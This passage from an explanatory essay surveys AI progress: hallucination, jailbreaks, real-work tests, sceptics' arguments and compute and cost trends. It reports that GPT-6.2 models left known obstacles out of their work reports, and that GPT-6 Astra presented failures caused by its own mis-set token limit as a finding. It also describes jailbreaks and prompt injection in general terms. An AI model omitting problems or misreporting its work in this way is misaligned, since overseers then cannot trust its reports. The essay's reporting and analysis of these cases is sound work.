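But vision has improved quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, made half as many errors on images as GPT-5.1 had four weeks earlier. Its score on a test of understanding computer screens rose from 64.2% to 86.3%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely changed since GPT-4, which suggests that better training on images mattered more than scale. Models have also improved at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which they must click the right things on the screen. In six months, the best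 models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Visual errors seem to be shrinking, though slowly, and better visual training seems to reduce them more than longer reasoning does.

### False statements

Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, traces this to both pretraining and post-training.

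In pretraining, errors arise because some facts follow no pattern. A model can work out the plural of an unfamiliar noun, but not a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score:

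p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure scores higher on average by declining to answer.

OpenAI's comparison of two of its small reasoning models shows how much this behaviour can change. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, even though it answered no more questions correctly.

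Larger models can store more facts, but the experiments with invented biographies suggest that size helps little with facts that appear only once in training. Adding more text doesn't solve this, because new text brings new facts that appear only once. Looking up the fact solves the problem if a reliable source has it.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. A "fact" is anything that the source of the training text could produce, so by this definition a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The framework also covers text that a model generates without a prompt. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate of false answers for a system that can search the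 web or decline a question, although some people take the theory to mean that hallucination is unavoidable, as the 2023 paper's title suggests.

Error rates have fallen in practice. In OpenAI's tests on anonymised ChatGPT requests, the share of answers with at least one error fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 to 6.2% for GPT-5.2. Both models could search the web and used their highest reasoning settings, so these rates are for a whole system at its best. Other AI models checked the answers. By November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, thought the gaps in the best models were no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, One Useful Thing).

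A related fault has become more common in at least one case. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A test that counts false statements would miss this, because a report can omit the main problem without containing a false sentence.

### Manipulated inputs

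A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. These inputs differ from ordinary hard questions because someone chose them to make the model fail. A model can become more accurate on average and still have many inputs that make it fail.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at the research group FAR AI attacked models whose parameter counts spanned three orders of magnitude. Without special training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. The researchers then tried adversarial training, in which a developer generates attacks and trains the model to resist them. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, and were often better at resisting new kinds.

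The attacker still had the advantage at the model sizes tested. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep the same success rate. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the upper hand. Adversarial training was more effective on larger models in these experiments, but increasing model size was not a substitute for it.

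Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion. In April 2026, the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that worked across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert testing, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). At the time, GPT-5.5 was more capable on individual cybersecurity tasks than any other model AISI had tested. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

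OpenAI also found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, although they were its most capable in cybersecurity. It responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, which thezvi describes as a partial remedy. Greater capability therefore did not automatically make the models robust. A low failure rate on known attacks would not prove that a model is robust either, because attackers can look for new ones after its release.

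### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022, researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Their contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, drew 99 entries. Eleven won a third prize, and the organisers awarded no first or second prizes.

One of the winning tasks is to judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given what they knew at the time. In the solved examples before the final question, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question breaks this pattern, for instance with a bad bet that wins. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to follow the pattern and judge the bet by its result. GPT-4 got almost all of these questions right.

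Jason Wei and other researchers at Google ran all 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again. On four, it was still falling at the largest size. The researchers suggested that many of these tasks contain an easier task that acts as a distraction. Given a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", a small model guesses, a medium one can identify mammals but overlooks the "not", and a large one can identify mammals and take the "not" into account.

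Scores that fall as models grow can later rise again, forming a U-shaped curve, so a researcher who tested only small and medium models would wrongly predict further decline. Expecting a recovery can also be wrong, because a score that is still falling at the largest size might never recover. Solved examples or written-out reasoning often helped on the prize tasks, so developers did not always have to wait for a larger model.

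Kelly and colleagues' exam has 52 similar questions, in which a model must follow a strict instruction that goes against what it would naturally write. A score of 98% means only about 11 wrong answers in the whole exam, and most of those are probably on visual questions. The best models have evidently become much better at resisting a familiar phrase or pattern when the question is short. They may still be vulnerable in longer tasks. Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy on questions with distracting details when it reasoned for longer.

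### Real work

The tests described so far all have short answers or a clear mark of success. Epoch AI ran a test closer to a job, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model then had one attempt, without human help.

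*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round, in October 2026, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its staff. That figure overstates how close they were to doing the job, because the requirements they missed tended to be the harder ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

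GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Every step after setting the limit could have been competent, and the report would still have been wrong.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two had roughly equal ECI scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Models tended to stick with their first attempt, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. The 17-point difference between models with similar ECI scores suggests that a higher ECI alone won't bring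 models up to the employee standard.

The average will also tend to understate progress. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always look difficult.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index began. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The gain is large, but the newer models also had better scaffolds.

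The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the human judges' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. To notice the flaw, a judge would have to open the model in the right software and inspect it. Current agents do this badly, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

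OpenAI has the most detailed figures from inside a company. The table combines two overlapping breakdowns of how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks without help, from its *Research acceleration* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

| Kind of task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
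| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. Success was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on those that would take four to eight hours, a difference of 11 points. The difference in success between monitoring a training run and writing code to serve models was 54 points.

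Both figures by length have risen a lot since March, when they were 23% and 13%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. People learn what the agents are good at and give them more of it, which would raise the rate, but they also try harder tasks as the agents improve, which would lower it. Some OpenAI researchers said that agents still lacked judgement about what research was worth doing.

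*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. It estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than projected from ECI scores. Timing methods could explain up to a factor of ten, because METR's times come from generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the project can be much faster. Even then, a gap of three or four times would remain, plausibly because the tasks are messier.

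### The sceptics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn to imitate their examples without learning the rule behind them. In one experiment, he trained a small network to output the same binary number it received, but gave it only even numbers, which end in 0. When he then gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1. On his view, a larger network with more examples would cover more cases but still fail outside them. He therefore expected false statements and unreliable reasoning to persist until developers combined networks with explicit symbols and rules.

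Models have since done well on many tasks that he might have expected them to fail. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Kelly and colleagues' exam includes questions that require following a symbolic rule while ignoring what the symbols mean. Although the models had no outside tools, about three quarters of all their wrong answers on the exam came from errors in visual perception.

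Marcus replies that models which write and run programs already combine networks and symbols, as he recommended. This is a fair defence of his advice but a weaker one of his prediction, because the network still has to write the right program for an unfamiliar problem. His expectation about false statements has held up better, but a new architecture alone would not fix them, since Kalai and colleagues' analysis doesn't depend on transformers or even on next-word prediction.

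Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more mathematical argument. If a model has a probability *e* of making a fatal error on each token, its chance of producing *n* tokens correctly is:

(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% for 1,000 tokens and practically zero for 10,000. Scaling might lower the error rate, but a long enough answer would still go wrong.

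The formula assumes that a model can't recover from an error. If a model notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.001%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 tokens rises to 90%. Reasoning models do correct themselves, and agents can run tests. GPT-5.5 can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Kelly and colleagues mention a proof of a more general version written for the proof checker Lean. Lean rejects any invalid step, so errors needn't accumulate. The argument still applies where nobody can detect the mistake, as in the experiment whose token limit was too low.

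LeCun's other argument has better support. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through their eyes as the largest models have from text, and argues that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works. The errors with depth and alignment fit this argument but don't prove it, because current models also train on images and are improving. If he is right, adding text would do little to reduce these errors, but adding video might help a lot.

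Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, does not think scaling has stopped working. He said in late 2024 that pretraining in its existing form would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later, he said that 100 times the scale would make models different but would not transform them. He thinks models generalize much worse than people do, and compares them to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but has less talent for other work than a student who practised for 100.

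Pretraining is still producing gains, as the rapid fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 shows. There is also some evidence that models are learning faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels. But Astra had already trained on far more text than any person could read, so the result shows that it can learn a new game efficiently, not that its training was efficient. It also won only 35% of games at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire's 2026 sequel, where the best human players win about 95%.

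Sutskever's view fits Epoch AI's results better than it fits the results of the games. Models were worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as coding. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style, it included so much information that the point was hard to find. A human designer given the same task made a simple chart.

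## What each further gain costs

An ability can keep improving with more spending long after the next gain is no longer worth the money. Suppose an agent solves 40% of a company's tasks when the company spends $1 on each, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but results on many tests of reasoning and agents follow this log-linear pattern over part of their range.

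| Spending per task | Tasks solved | Extra cost of the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | |
| $10 | 50% | $9 |
| $100 | 60% | $90 |
| $1,000 | 70% | $900 |
| $10,000 | 80% | $9,000 |

The fourth step adds no more than the first but costs a thousand times as much. If a solved task is worth $2,000, ten more points are worth $200 per task on average, so the company should buy two steps and stop. If a solved task is worth $100,000, it should buy all four. On a graph with a logarithmic cost axis, the results form a straight line, which doesn't show where to stop.

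In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the researcher Toby Ord reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, at about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3.

### Chips, power and money

Developers of larger models pay mainly for chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these growth rates:

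| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |

Training compute has grown twice as fast each year as the supply of new computing power. Developers can keep this up for a while by training for longer and taking a larger share of the chips, but neither can continue indefinitely. Each year, training runs have become about 1.4 times as long, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects developers to reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, training compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×.

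The leading companies are also taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Two more years at that pace would bring its spending to over $600 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that global capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once a few companies use most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total production.

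The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt, and one of that size takes about two years to build. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, all of Colossus 2 could supply roughly 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. That is 28 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, and equals about two years of growth in training compute at the past rate. But such a run would leave no chips at the site for customers or experiments.

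Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 2.5 times Colossus 2's computing power by January 2028. Growth of 5× a year would require about 6.5 times Colossus 2's power by then. Developers would therefore have to combine sites or accept slower growth, and slower growth would make progress depend more on better methods.

### The remaining text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, as many now do.

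DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of that stock. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, training text grows about 2.2-fold a year. A developer starting from V4 Pro's level would then be training on the whole stock in under three years.

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for differences in quality and for repeated training on the same text, so developers cannot gain much more by repeating it. The estimate excludes private text, images, video and model-written text. Running short would therefore make further gains more expensive rather than end them. A developer could pay people to write examples or use compute to rephrase old text. Rephrasing helped in small experiments, but with diminishing returns.

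### Whether RL has become too expensive

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because developers were using so little RL. A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by only 9% if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if RL already uses as much compute as pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord interprets a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 as showing that xAI was using as much compute for RL as for pretraining by July 2025.

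Ord also argues that RL yields small gains for the compute it uses. In OpenAI's announcement of o1, graphs of its scores on the AIME mathematics competition show a rise from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Extrapolating from the percentages gives a factor closer to 4,000, but a later OpenAI graph is close to his estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

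From this, Ord estimates how much more compute it would take to match the gain from a new generation of GPT, which until GPT-4 meant a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. By the estimates he uses, it would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and therefore about a million times as much RL compute. In October 2025, he thought developers might manage one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute.

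These figures come from a few points on graphs with unnumbered horizontal axes, mostly for one company and one mathematics test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that a better RL method can change the slope. In one small-scale comparison, scores rose more than twice as fast with a newer method as with GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the total cost.

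Later progress suggests that Ord's exchange rate is not a limit. Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, without anything like a millionfold increase in compute. The rate may still describe the gains from more RL compute when the tasks and methods stay the same.

### The dispute over inference bills

Ord is also concerned that RL improves models largely by teaching them to use longer reasoning. In one comparison he cites, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model, and more of the gain came from the longer reasoning than from RL's improvement at equal length. Those extra tokens add to the cost of every use, whereas the developer pays for RL training only once.

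*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) examines how this affects agents, using a METR chart of time horizon against cost. Ord divided the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage. For a human software engineer, he used $120 an hour.

| Agent | Lower-cost example | Near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
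| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour, on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, on 1.5-hour tasks |

An agent fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so GPT-5 would cost about $240 per hour of successful work on the 2-hour tasks, even if someone could spot the failures for free. Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He took this as moderate evidence that the METR trend partly reflects unsustainable spending and that practical use will fall increasingly far behind it.

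Ord lists several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to be estimates based on o1 and could be several times too high. Some models also gave their answers only at the last moment, which makes it hard to see when they stopped improving.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that a larger bill may reflect a larger job, for which a person would also charge more. He expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to the length of the task up to some point, after which each further gain takes more and more compute. If a better model extends the proportional range, it can do longer tasks at the same fraction of the human cost, and developers can repeat that kind of gain without making AI uncompetitive. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, except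 for the gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much higher spending relative to human cost.

His graphs do not test this, because he drew them with invented data to illustrate the idea, but Ord's figures give him some support. GPT-4's time horizon was only about 4 minutes, whereas GPT-5 did 45-minute tasks for about a ninth of the human cost, so the improvement did not come from raising spending to the level of a human wage. In January 2026, METR's David Rein said in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that agents were still much cheaper than people on METR's tasks, though he did not have exact costs. He expected very long tasks to become expensive.

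*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025 with the prices of the tokens each model used. Because a benchmark's questions stay the same, a higher cost cannot be due to longer tasks. The study compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose at constant cost. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast at constant cost. Higher spending explained much less of the improvement on AIME (mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (programming), possibly because reinforcement learning had improved these skills without always requiring longer answers.

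Ord therefore seems closer to the truth about difficult science questions, and Greenblatt about programming, which is closer to what METR measures. The programming result is less certain because it comes from only 21 price records, compared with 138 for GPQA Diamond. The study also doesn't cover the long agent tasks of 2026. METR could settle the dispute for those tasks by publishing the cost of successful runs by task length and checking whether the cost per human hour is rising.

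### The same ability for less

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A user who always wants the best model may therefore pay more each year, even as last year's level of ability becomes much cheaper.

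Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of the fall. To separate these from technical progress, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to their running cost because any company can run them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and distillation.

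Epoch AI earlier estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. That estimate compared prices per token, which leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI now puts the decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

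In the invented table at the start of this section, a tenfold fall in prices would cut the cost of the third step from $900 to $90, so the company whose tasks are worth $2,000 would find it worth buying. With the same budget, the company could move up one row each year if prices fell tenfold annually, or one row every 17 months if they fell fivefold annually. At these rates, the thousandfold cost gap between o3 and a person on the puzzles would close in three to four years. Ord estimated about five years, assuming prices fall fourfold each year.

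Prices may not keep falling this fast for every ability. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size cannot become good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models distilled from larger ones are also more brittle, and tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Prices fall fastest for high scores, by a factor of 31 a year for the top range on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 for the lowest. The price of a new ability may therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

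### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed a more direct way to compare the costs of AI and people. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. The measure suits current agents because they tend to make quick early gains and then stall.

METR studied how much work further gains took in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

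Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

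The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A buyer should usually stop paying for the agent before it reaches its horizon. At the horizon, the agent and the human have achieved equal improvements for the same total cost, but the last few hundred dollars spent on the agent bought much less improvement than they would have if spent on a human. Running the agent again doesn't solve this if it can find only certain kinds of improvement and has already found most of them.

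The agents' improvements were also less useful than their speed suggests. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest included tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target. On the other hand, a better setup would cost less. METR gave each agent 32 chips to use continuously, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most bills. But METR doubts that a better setup would change the horizons much. The starting record also included some improvements that AI had already found, which left fewer for the agents.

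All the horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates had gone into the contest. But they cover only agents working alone. A researcher who uses an agent for the cheap early gains and then takes over might do better than either would alone.

METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports their results in a related contest to improve the optimizer, the part of training that adjusts the parameters. The company measured how far each agent closed the gap between a baseline and the human record. The middle column is calculated from the company's published scores.

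| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Opus 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap in a day as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 was still improving long after the first day. If the same holds in METR's contest, Opus 5 and Fable 5 should have longer expenditure horizons. We can't tell how much longer, because Prime Intellect's results are not in dollars and the runs differed in length. Some models may also have known about past records. When METR started agents from a 2024 record in its contest, Opus 4.7 explicitly applied improvements that people had made later.

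If an agent's returns never fell below a human's, the two cost curves would not cross, so the expenditure horizon would no longer exist. Developers would then have no reason to switch to a person at any budget, at least on problems with a clear score.

### What limits each source of gain

The sources of improvement run into different limits, and the bills come at different times.

| Source | Main limit | When the cost falls due |
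|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Chips and power | During training, and again with every token in use |
| More or better text | Supply of useful text | During training |
| More RL | Tasks with reliable scoring, then compute | Mostly during training, but often with longer answers in use |
| Longer reasoning | Price per answer | At every use |

How much people will use a model therefore affects which gain is cheapest. If $500 million of extra training saves 5 cents of reasoning on every answer, it pays for itself after 10 billion answers. That could make sense for a popular assistant, but not for a specialised system that answers a million questions. However, extra reasoning cannot always replace extra training. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute reached higher scores at every inference budget, and that the advantage of larger models was greatest on long, difficult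 tasks.

Chips also limit longer reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the average task came to need ten times as many tokens over the same period, agents could complete fewer than half as many tasks as before.
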